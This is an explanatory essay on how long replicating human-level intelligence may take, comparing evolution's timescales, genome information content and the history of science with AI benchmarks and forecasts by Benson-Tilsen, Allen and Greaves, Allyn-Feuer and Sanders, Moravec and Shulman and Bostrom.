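# How long it is likely to take to replicate human-level intelligence, judged by evolution and the history of science

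## The question and the timescales it compares

Human-level intelligence is the ability to do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a person. A machine with this ability is often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Natural selection took about four billion years to get from the first cells to humans. Modern science is about four centuries old, and researchers have pursued artificial intelligence under that name for seventy years. Biologists cannot yet fully reproduce a living cell or a worm's nervous system. Several large companies are still trying to build AGI. People who offer timelines, or forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive, often appeal to these precedents.

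People draw different lessons from the same facts. Some think human-level machines are a long way off, because evolution took billions of years and scientists in a young field still cannot rebuild a worm. Others think engineers will probably succeed soon, because even evolution, which has no goal, produced human intelligence. A third group thinks the precedents are very weak evidence for either an early or a late date, since engineers may reach the same abilities by a route that has little to do with biology.

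### The dates

The oldest date in the comparison is one of the least certain. Specialists dispute the few candidate fossils from the Earth's early history, so biologists rely on molecular clocks. Biologists count the genetic differences between living species, use fossils of known age to estimate how fast such differences accumulate, and use that rate to calculate when the species last shared an ancestor. *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) gives a molecular-clock range of 4.33 to 4.09 billion years ago for the last universal common ancestor, the organism or population from which everything now alive descends. Life must have begun earlier, since that ancestor already lived in an established ecosystem.

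Molecular clocks are least reliable near the root of the tree of life, where there is the least evidence to calibrate them. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* partly avoids this problem by using genes that duplicated before that ancestor lived. Each later split between species appears twice in such a gene's family tree, so one fossil date can calibrate the tree at both points.

Estimates for the split between the human and chimpanzee lines fall in a narrower range, but the date is not settled. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, published in 2025, puts it at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. A 2021 review, *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes*, lists earlier estimates ranging from about 5 million to 10.6 million years ago.

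| Event | When | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| First life | Before about 4.1–4.3 billion years ago | Molecular clocks for the last universal common ancestor |
| First nervous systems | Roughly 600 million years ago | Comparison of living animals, with few fossils |
| First mammals | About 200–225 million years ago | Fossils; the date depends on where one draws the line |
| Split from chimpanzees | 5.5–6.3 million years ago | Complete ape genomes |
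| *Homo sapiens* | About 300,000 years ago | Fossils from Morocco |
| Modern science | About 400 years ago | Convention: the generation of Galileo and Bacon |
| Cell theory | 1838–39 | Publications by Schleiden and Schwann |
| Structure of DNA | 1953 | Publication by Watson and Crick |
| AI as a field | 1956 | The Dartmouth summer project |

The table gives several answers to how long evolution took, depending on the starting point. Counting from the last universal common ancestor gives about 4.2 billion years. Counting from the first nervous systems gives 600 million, about a seventh of that. Someone who thinks the hard part was getting from an ape's mind to a human one would count from the split with chimpanzees, about six million years ago, which gives a figure some 700 times smaller than the first.

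The human timescale depends just as much on what is counted. Four hundred years of science include more than two hundred in which nobody knew that plants and animals consist of cells. If we count only the years in which people have tried to build intelligent machines, we start in the middle of the twentieth century.

### Units and distinctions

Years are an awkward unit here anyway, because a year of natural selection and a year of engineering contain very different amounts of trial and error. Forecasters often count computation instead. Their unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: multiplying 3.7 by 2.1 is one FLOP, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ of them. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means such operations per second, and measures the speed of a machine.)

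Quantities this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Four billion years is seven orders of magnitude longer than four centuries. Raw computation does not account for better algorithms, so forecasters use effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that trains its next model with ten times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient has raised its effective compute thirtyfold.

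Forecasters who distrust such calculations may turn to a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new one is or how long it will take. The estimate depends heavily on which cases they choose. The Apollo programme and the pursuit of fusion power both fit the class of "large engineering projects with government money". Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, while researchers have been working on fusion power since the 1950s.

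Two distinctions matter more than any of these units. The first is between matching a function and copying a mechanism. Matching a function means building something that does what a living system does, by any means. A pocket calculator does sums, for example, though nothing in it resembles a neuron. Copying a mechanism means reproducing how the living system works, part by part, as a neuron-by-neuron model of a worm would. Definitions of AGI usually ask only for the function. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They judge a system on what it can accomplish in each, regardless of how it does so. They also expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to machines. If they are right, AI companies may never need to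 copy mechanisms, which is what biologists have struggled to do with worms and cells.

The other distinction is between whether human-level machine intelligence is feasible and when it will arrive. People easily confuse the two, as the grant proposal for the Dartmouth project shows. John McCarthy wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's name to it. The four conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, which is a claim about feasibility and implies no date. They also expected a group of ten to make a significant advance within one summer, and this prediction about timing was much less successful than the conjecture. The existence of human brains is strong evidence that matter can be intelligent, but predicting the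 decade in which machines will match them requires further premises.

### What AI can and cannot do in December 2026

AI now beats nearly everyone at some work whose results a computer can check, but it remains uneven at work that calls for judgment or careful looking. In mathematics, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how prime numbers are distributed, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities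 and decide which results to pursue. By the company's own figures, its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did reach "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" a year before. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong wrote in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which gave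 eight models three tries at each of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best model found the answer 65.6% of the time.

### Why the definition changes the answer

Human-level intelligence has therefore been partly achieved, and how much remains to be built depends on what counts as human-level intelligence. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, it suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked some of the field's veterans for their views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years ago, with the first large language models. He considers generality separate from skill: a calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas those early models were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks AGI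 has not come yet, because a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first.

By Agüera y Arcas's definition, machines have already reached human-level intelligence, so there is nothing left to forecast. Bach's definition is harder to meet because it covers how efficiently a system learns as well as what it can do, so a machine could match every human performance and still not meet it.

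Even if everyone agreed to compare performance alone, they would still have to choose which people to compare against. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point, because human abilities vary so much with education, culture and access to tools, and that humans are not fully general either, being adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks. This seems right, but people can still fix a reference point by convention, as Burnell and colleagues do. They propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They then describe one level at which a system scores above the sample's median in all ten faculties, and another at which it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. A forecaster could call either level human-level, though systems might reach the second years after the first.

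How the scores are combined also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take a well-educated adult as the standard and average a system's scores across ten cognitive domains. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5, then a leading model, 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide the complete lack of an ability. A system with perfect marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score 90%, even if the tenth were the ability to store long-term memories, without which it could hardly do a job. A geometric mean, which here is the tenth root of the product of the scores, would give the same system zero. A definition that asks for "virtually any cognitive task" is closer to the geometric mean, because one large gap is enough to fail it.

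Whether a system has reached human level also depends on how often it has to be right. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, while the people who tested the questions got 90.8%. By that measure the models are above human level, even though the test favoured people because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four testers had solved and that some earlier model had got wrong.

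To test consistency, they then counted a set as passed only if a model answered all four questions correctly on four tries each. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%, and across all 18 models in the study, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The comparison with people at this stricter standard is incomplete, because the human testers didn't go through the same sixteen tries. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, a person would get all sixteen right only about a fifth of the time. The true figure would be higher if people's mistakes cluster on particular questions, as they probably do, but we don't know how much higher.

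The choice of tasks may matter most. METR grades tasks by how long they take a person, and commentators often summarise a model by the longest task it can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such estimates, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their own companies. The benchmarks implied that in September 2026 the best models could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% success, which is 133 times his central estimate of about twelve minutes from OpenAI's data. Naam is arguing against the benchmark estimates, and critics have objected that the companies' records may include tasks that are impossible to complete. Even a large correction for that would leave a wide gap between the two measures.

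## The case that human-level intelligence is a long way off

AI systems that score well on benchmarks and do much worse at real work give one reason to think that a lot of work remains. People who expect a long wait often add a second reason, drawn from evolution and biology, which does not depend on how any current model performs. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection tried an immense number of designs on living organisms over about four billion years, and the designs that worked survive in the organisms alive today.
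2. Those designs contain a huge stock of ideas about how to grow, move, perceive and think. Biologists can read a genome or map a brain's connections without finding out what most of the ideas are.
3. Modern science has had only about four centuries to uncover those ideas.
4. In that time nobody has designed a living bacterium from scratch, or made a computer model that fully behaves like a worm with 302 neurons.
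5. A human mind is far more complicated than a bacterium or a worm.
6. Whoever builds a machine with the abilities of a human mind must therefore still find a great many ideas, and that will probably take a long time.

Hardly anyone disputes the history. The weak point is the last step, which assumes that engineers need a stock of ideas comparable to evolution's and have no quick way to get one. (The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo denies that they need one, and points to aeroplanes, which fly without most of what a bird has.)

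### Synthetic bacteria

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk, defends that last step in *Bioanchors 2*. He accepts most of the usual reasons for expecting fast progress: researchers drop dead ends and turn to new obstacles, investors put far more money into the field than they used to, and AI speeds up AI research. But he objects that these reasons all concern speed. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how much researchers already have of what AGI requires, and he thinks nobody knows that.

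Forecasters usually rely on comparisons. Some treat AI as a child growing up, or as an employee who takes on harder work each year. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that AI went from "dumber than a child" to "expert level" within a few years in many fields, and that the distance from there to beyond the top geniuses is shorter, so AI should cover it in less time. Benson-Tilsen distrusts such comparisons because they rank systems by what they do without considering how they do it, and overlook the possibility that AGI depends on many ideas that nobody has found yet.

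He proposes instead that AGI is to human minds as synthetic bacteria are to natural bacteria. To count as synthetic by his standard, the artificial organism must grow, divide, repair itself, avoid toxins and predators, compete for resources and evolve new traits. Its makers must also have developed it largely independently of natural bacteria.

A natural bacterium's genome holds the kind of ideas needed to design a new bacterium, in the form of chemical pathways, regulatory networks and programs for growth and division. Biologists can read every letter of the genome, but that doesn't enable them to design a different bacterium that uses the same ideas. Knowing that selection on random variation produced the genome doesn't help much either, because repeating that process would be extremely slow. Selection depended on whether organisms survived and reproduced among real competitors. Recreating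 those conditions would take a lot of resources, and Benson-Tilsen expects substitutes that need fewer to bring only small gains.

He concedes that AI researchers have much less to do than evolution did, because natural genomes are full of redundant mechanisms, accumulated damage and arbitrary choices that a designer could skip. But researchers can't tell in advance which parts they can skip, and finding a way round a problem is itself work. This seems right, though "much less" could mean half of evolution's work or a millionth of it, and the comparison with bacteria doesn't show which.

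Benson-Tilsen's most useful point may be that copying a design is poor evidence of the ability to create one. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, assembled a bacterial genome from chemically made pieces of DNA and got a cell to live on it. In 2016 the institute did this again with a genome from which it had deleted everything it could, leaving the smallest genome of any self-replicating organism. The cells live and grow, but the institute took the designs of the genes from nature, so the cells' performance reveals little about what its biologists could design themselves. Benson-Tilsen thinks the same of language models that write programs. The programs work, but the models learned from code that people had already written, so their skill may make the engineers who trained them seem more capable than they are.

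The comparison is weaker for language models than for cells. A copied genome does roughly the same thing in its new cell as it did in the old one. Language models, however, have now helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that was not in their training data, which copying alone cannot explain. Recombining methods that people invented might explain much of this progress, and someone on Benson-Tilsen's side could still argue that inventing new methods is a separate, harder problem.

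He uses the same analogy to explain why benchmarks can mislead. A sceptic asked what synthetic life still can't do might say, a little at random, that it can't process fructose. A few months later, someone might put enzymes into a blob of oil and get it to process fructose. The blob obviously wouldn't be alive, and the sceptic wouldn't be cheating by saying so, because she had only named the first missing ability that came to mind. Similarly, a chemist might make fatty molecules that clump together, form bubbles and split in two. A video of them would look strikingly lifelike, and the work would be some kind of progress, but nobody could tell how much. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made many difficult measurements cheap all at once, but most of the work of designing an organism remained.

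A comment on the essay adds a parallel from the study of animals. Researchers once proposed tool use as the mark of humans, but found that chimpanzees use tools. They then proposed making tools, which some birds turned out to do, and later using tools to make other tools, which also turned out to occur in rare cases. All of these criteria failed, but humans are still plainly a different sort of animal from crows.

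That is a fair defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, but it makes the view hard to test. If no list of abilities captures what is missing, no amount of progress on abilities can count against the view. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that affects the world as greatly as humanity does and in the same way, by working out how to work things out and then using what it learns to make powerful artefacts. The definition is clear enough, but a forecaster could confirm that a system meets it only once those effects had begun.

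Nobody has built a bacterium from scratch, partly because companies also have little economic reason to. Natural bacteria cost almost nothing and are easy to edit, so a company that wants insulin puts a human gene into *E. coli*. Expert human labour, by contrast, is expensive, and companies spend enormous sums trying to automate it. AI experiments also run at the speed of computers, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. For both reasons, progress towards AGI will probably be faster than progress in synthetic life has been.

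### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made an older version of the case in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were arguing against the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that faster computers are not enough for human-level AI, which also needs the right software. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. In their view, duplication fails because a scan shows where the parts of a brain are but not how they behave. In their analogy, recounted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete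 diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate how the bird flies.

They expected slow progress on the other two routes because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need "more and more specialized knowledge" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*) and more complicated theories, so each advance makes the next one harder. They expected the brake to be especially strong in brain science because, they wrote, evolution had refined each neural circuit individually for its own job. They concluded that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in *Week 6*, a post on a Harvard course blog). They added that breakthroughs in such fields come irregularly and so don't support forecasts that rely on steady acceleration.

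Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book. His main arguments, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints, first address Allen and Greaves's charge that trends in technology are not laws of nature and "work until they don't". Kurzweil replied that single projects surprise people while the overall trend holds, just as nobody can predict the path of a single gas molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He also pointed out that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved to another technology and computing kept getting cheaper. These are decent arguments about the price of computation, but they don't answer Allen and Greaves's objection that cheap computation would not supply the software.

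Others thought the software would not require much understanding. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. Kurzweil disowned this idea. He wanted to learn how types of neurons work and how the brain connects its modules, and to use this to guide AI. The economist Robin Hanson remarked in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* that simulating a brain without understanding it should appeal more to pessimists like himself. He expected that understanding how the brain is organised would take a long time, so a copy might well come first.

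Fifteen years later, the complexity brake may still describe neuroscience well, but it has not slowed AI much. Allen and Greaves held that nobody could write the necessary software without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition. Engineers have since trained neural networks that write programs, hold conversations and carry out research tasks, although the engineers don't understand the brain and only partly understand what the networks have learned. Kurzweil's expectation was little more accurate, since insights from brain scanning contributed little to these systems. Whatever AI still lacks, such as sound judgement on open-ended work, might yet require that deep understanding, but the 2011 argument gives no particular reason to believe so.

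### The size of evolution's recipe

Kurzweil had a better reply to the claim that evolution refined every circuit separately. Evolution passes on its designs mainly through the genome, and the genome is small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes

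Everyone inherits two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little information. So all the information for building a human being that evolution has stored in DNA would fit on a memory stick, including the information for the liver, the skin and the immune system.

Kurzweil takes the argument further by compressing the genome, since some sequences repeat hundreds of thousands of times. A press report quoted on Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010) puts his estimate of the compressed size at 50 million bytes. His *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* gives 30 to 100 million, and Edge's *One Half an Argument* gives 23 million, which he notes is less than Microsoft Word. Estimates that differ by a factor of four are a weak basis for the argument. The uncompressed figure of 750 megabytes doesn't depend on such judgements and is enough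 to make the point.

An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Recording each in a single byte would take about 130,000 times the capacity of the genome, so the genome can't contain a list of them. It must hold rules for growing a brain, which the body applies repeatedly. If Allen and Greaves meant literally that evolution shaped every circuit individually, they can't be right. The genome's limited capacity also weakens the second step of the long-wait argument, because the design information evolution has accumulated is no larger than many ordinary pieces of software.

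But a short recipe can be very hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key takes up only 16 bytes, yet guessing it would take about 10³⁸ tries on average. There are about 10 to the power of 1.8 billion possible genomes of human length. Evolution did not have to guess blindly among them, because selection rewarded partial successes. The difficulty of the search depends on how often it did so, which can't be determined from the length of the genome. The Venter Institute's minimal cell is a smaller example. Its genome has about 531,000 base pairs, or 133 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. Biologists still had to make it by cutting down a natural genome, because they did not know how to design one from scratch.

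A genome also depends on the living egg cell around it, where chemistry folds proteins into shape without the genome having to specify how. Growing the same brain in a computer would require simulating that chemistry or finding a substitute for it. The 750 megabytes therefore understate how hard it is to copy an organism, though this matters less to an engineer who only wants a machine with the same abilities.

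Biologists have also objected that the finished brain contains much that the genome does not specify. PZ Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010), agrees that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but he describes each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell there, as "unique as a snowflake". He says that the differences between these neurons matter, and that they arise during development and through experience rather than being in the genome.

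Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate how much raw information a person gets from experience, based on the nerves that carry signals into the brain. They use a deliberately low figure of a million fibres, each carrying about 100 bits a second. Over 30 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly eight million times the information in the genome.

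| Quantity | Approximate size in megabytes |
|---|---|
| Genome of the minimal cell made in 2016 | 0.13 |
| Human genome, on Kurzweil's compressed estimates | 23–100 |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 750 |
| One byte for each connection in a human brain | 100 million |
| Sensory input over 30 years, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 6 billion |

Most sensory input is repetitive (a person can look at the same wall for hours), so the last figure exaggerates how much anyone learns. Even after a drastic reduction, it would far exceed the information in the genome. Kurzweil accepted that experience and learning add a significant amount of information, and answered that AI systems can learn too. His answer is a good one, because learning makes a finished brain far more complicated than its recipe without making evolution's contribution any larger, and engineers have plenty of data to train their machines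 on. The bound still leaves open how hard it is to find a recipe that learns as well as a person does.

### From past failures to a probability

Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Sanders at OpenAI when they wrote their paper for a forecasting contest. To put a number on the sceptical view, they listed ten things that would all have to happen for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less by 2043. They gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities to get 0.4%. Several of the ten, such as avoiding a war over Taiwan, have nothing to do with biology or the history of technology, but three do.

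One is the discovery of the necessary algorithms, to which they gave a 60% chance. They looked at four tasks that they considered far easier than AGI but that AI had not mastered by 2023. An ant has 250,000 neurons and walks almost as soon as it emerges as an adult, while robots with neural networks still tripped on flat floors. Leaders of OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm, had expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but their simulated worms could not crawl or eat.

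They collected 31 forecasts about self-driving cars made since 1940, and graded 27 as too optimistic and the other four as still undecided. Eight of the 31 came from the chief executive of Tesla, and people who announce dates in public tend to be enthusiasts, so the collection is not a fair sample of expert opinion. Their explanation for the delays is more persuasive than the count. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could play 44 million games in nine hours because a game on a computer costs almost nothing, whereas practice on real roads is slow and expensive, and dangerous situations are rare.

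Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2022 there was a global shortage of radiologists. Kevin Fischer, who built an AI company with radiologists, gave some of the reasons AI had not replaced them. A radiologist can recognise a rare condition after seeing one example, and much of the job is discussing findings with other doctors.

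Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side". Some of their examples have held up better than others. Waymo has since extended its driverless taxi service to several American cities, and humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, although most of them did not finish. American hospitals were still short of radiologists that year. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, which no ant or worm can do. The argument from walking and worms depends on the assumption that a task which is easy for a small brain must be an early step on the way to AGI, and this progress makes that assumption doubtful.

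They gave a 40% chance that machines would learn faster than people do. Humans need 20 to 30 years to master many skilled jobs, mostly through trial and error, one attempt after another. An AI chef that has to refine its technique by baking a hundred soufflés in sequence can't do it any faster than a human chef. This is still a sensible worry about physical skills, but it has proved weak for work on a computer, because language models learned to program in far less time than a human apprenticeship takes by processing text in parallel.

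The lowest of the three figures, 16%, concerns the cost of running the finished system. Earlier estimates put the brain's computation at around 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised that to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹. They cite an experiment in which researchers needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of one pyramidal neuron, which adds three orders of magnitude. They add two more because a neuron computes whether to fire perhaps 100 times a second, including the times it doesn't fire. But the experiment measures the computation needed to imitate a neuron closely, and a machine may be able to match human abilities without doing that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this by assuming that AGI could need anywhere from one ten-thousandth of the brain's computation to 10,000 times as much.

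These three figures multiply to just under 4%, and the other seven conditions lower the estimate by another factor of ten. The failures with worms, walking, driving and radiology bear directly only on the first figure, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still thought that condition more likely than not to be met by 2043. They also thought that AGI too expensive to transform the economy might well exist by then, and that transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

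Allyn-Feuer and Sanders find it implausible that training AGI would take as much computation as the whole of evolution. Some forecasters allow that it might, which is one of the strongest arguments for a long wait. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that the genome's few billion bits could not usefully hold the results of so much more computation than one brain performs in a lifetime. They prefer to start from what a single person learns between birth and the age of about thirty. A small genome could still have taken a very large search to find, so its size does not settle the matter. But it is telling that they reject the argument even though they put the chance of AGI transforming the economy by 2043 at under 1%.

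### Whether the argument gives a date

AI Impacts made a criticism of Allen and Greaves that applies to the whole case. If someone says only that progress is slow and that there is a long way to go, nobody can work out whether the field will arrive by a particular year. That would take some measure of the distance and of the speed. (Evolution's own timetable cannot supply the distance, partly because only a planet on which minds did evolve has anyone to read it.)

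How long the remaining work takes depends heavily on whether research speeds up or slows down. Suppose the work would take 50 years at today's pace. If the pace doubles every three years, researchers will finish in about 11 years. With the same doubling, ten times as much work would take them about 21 years. But if the pace halves every thirty years, as it might under a strong complexity brake, they will never finish even the smaller task, because all their future work will add up to only about 43 years' worth at today's pace.

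The doubling and halving times here are only illustrative, but they show that a large number of undiscovered ideas implies a long wait only if research doesn't speed up much. Benson-Tilsen's analogy addresses only how many ideas remain. Allen and Greaves made a claim about the pace of research, and AI's progress since 2011 has damaged that claim more than any other part of their argument.

Benson-Tilsen does not predict a date. He writes that true synthetic life might come next year, though it probably won't, or it might take "20 years or 50 years or more". In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he says he wants to argue that AGI "isn't extremely likely" to come within ten years, and he would like more people to prepare for the possibility that it takes several decades. This is a reasonable warning against confidence. It should probably lead someone who puts the chance of AGI within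 five years at 95% to lower that estimate, but someone who puts it at 40% could already have taken the argument into account.

Forecasters who reach a late date from considerations like these also rely on other evidence. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI gave a median of 2055 to 2060 for when economic growth in the United States will exceed 5% a year, presumably because of AGI. He thinks evolution's record suggests that some abilities are deeply complex, but he also draws on what he has seen of AI itself, such as its slow progress at acting independently and its failures at simple tasks that depend on context. In the same conversation, his colleague Matthew Barnett gave a median of 2035 to 2040.

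## The case that evolution's success makes it feasible soon

Some people think the history of evolution suggests that human-level intelligence can be replicated soon, though others take it as a sign of a long wait. Natural selection produced human minds without a goal or foresight. Engineers can plan, borrow each other's results and quickly drop bad designs, so on this view they should replicate human-level intelligence much faster than evolution produced it.

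The roboticist Hans Moravec has made this case since the 1970s. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aeroplanes. Evolution had also produced several intelligent animals under tight constraints. He concluded in 1976 that people could be very confident of producing intelligence themselves before long.

The philosopher David Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises:

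1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, especially the words "before long". Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, takes them to mean roughly "within centuries". Moravec gave earlier dates. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) he thought machines might equal humans by the next decade, and in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) explains how he got such dates from trends in computer hardware. Evolution's success made him confident that human-level machines were possible, but he didn't get his dates from it, so they could move by half a century without changing the argument.

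In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from John McCarthy's computer files, the writer doubts that hardware was the problem. He sees no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thinks the computers of 1976 could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough.

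### Two arguments in one

The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument apart. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that it can mean two different things. It may mean that evolution's success shows the problem to be fairly easy, so that engineers will probably solve it by one method or another. They call this the argument from problem difficulty:

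1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Or it may mean that engineers could use evolution's own method. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, keeps those that score best, and repeats. The argument from evolutionary algorithms starts with the same two premises but then relies on computing power:

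1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to carry out as much selection as our ancestors went through, and to do it on a human timescale.
4. Engineers will then be able to evolve human-level intelligence in a computer.

The premise about computers looks doubtful, since Shulman and Bostrom estimate that another century of hardware progress would not be enough unless cleverer search greatly reduced the computation needed. Chalmers replies that engineers need only a process similar enough to evolution to produce an intelligent system, and that it could take a quite different route from the history of life. That is fair, but the argument then depends on how much computation a cleverer route would save, which nobody knows.

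The argument from problem difficulty avoids that calculation, but it must assume that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, defends a version of this assumption by treating evolution's achievements as an upper limit on difficulty. Evolution has large populations and many generations, but it can only explore small changes to designs that already work. People can plan and use theories, though they have less time and fewer resources. They have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are all relatively hard for evolution. Shulman allows that people's advantage may vary from one problem to another.

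The difficulty of replicating what evolution has produced seems to vary a great deal. The same argument would apply equally well to a living bacterium, yet nobody has designed one from scratch. AI researchers do have stronger commercial backing and faster experiments than biologists, but these are facts about engineers and their tools that can't be inferred from evolution's success.

Shulman and Bostrom recognize this difficulty. Confidence in engineers has to come from somewhere outside the evolutionary argument, and someone with enough of it would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution can't, so he doesn't need the argument. AI's record since 2012 has supplied a good deal of that outside support. Evolution's example adds to it, but probably not by much.

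### From apes to humans

Another argument for short timelines is that human intelligence evolved quickly from that of apes. When the human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago, 99% of the history of nervous systems had already passed. At 25 years to a generation, only about 240,000 generations separate us from the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. That seems too few for selection to have produced many new mental mechanisms. Perhaps human intelligence required only a few of them, and otherwise more of what apes already had.

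Jessica Cantlon and her co-author reviewed evidence from animals, children, neuroscience and machine learning, and concluded that small, gradual gains in processing power are enough to explain the major advances in human intelligence (Carnegie Mellon University, *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*). Luntz (2024) reports in *Human Brains Grew Steadily Over Millions Of Years* that human brains grew without sudden leaps. If more processing power accounts for most of the difference between apes and humans, an engineer with a machine as capable as an ape might close much of the remaining gap by making it bigger.

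Critics reply that many changes could have happened in a short time, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, so for most animals the extra intelligence isn't worth the energy and time. If some change in our ancestors' way of life made it worthwhile, useful mutations would have spread much faster than before. The six million years would then reflect the strength of selection more than the number of changes.

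Culture also complicates the comparison. Much of what people can do depends on knowledge that earlier generations collected, so a modest improvement in learning from others could have had very large effects over time. Evolution would still have needed only a small number of inventions to produce that improvement, but an engineer who only enlarged an ape's brain might not reproduce them.

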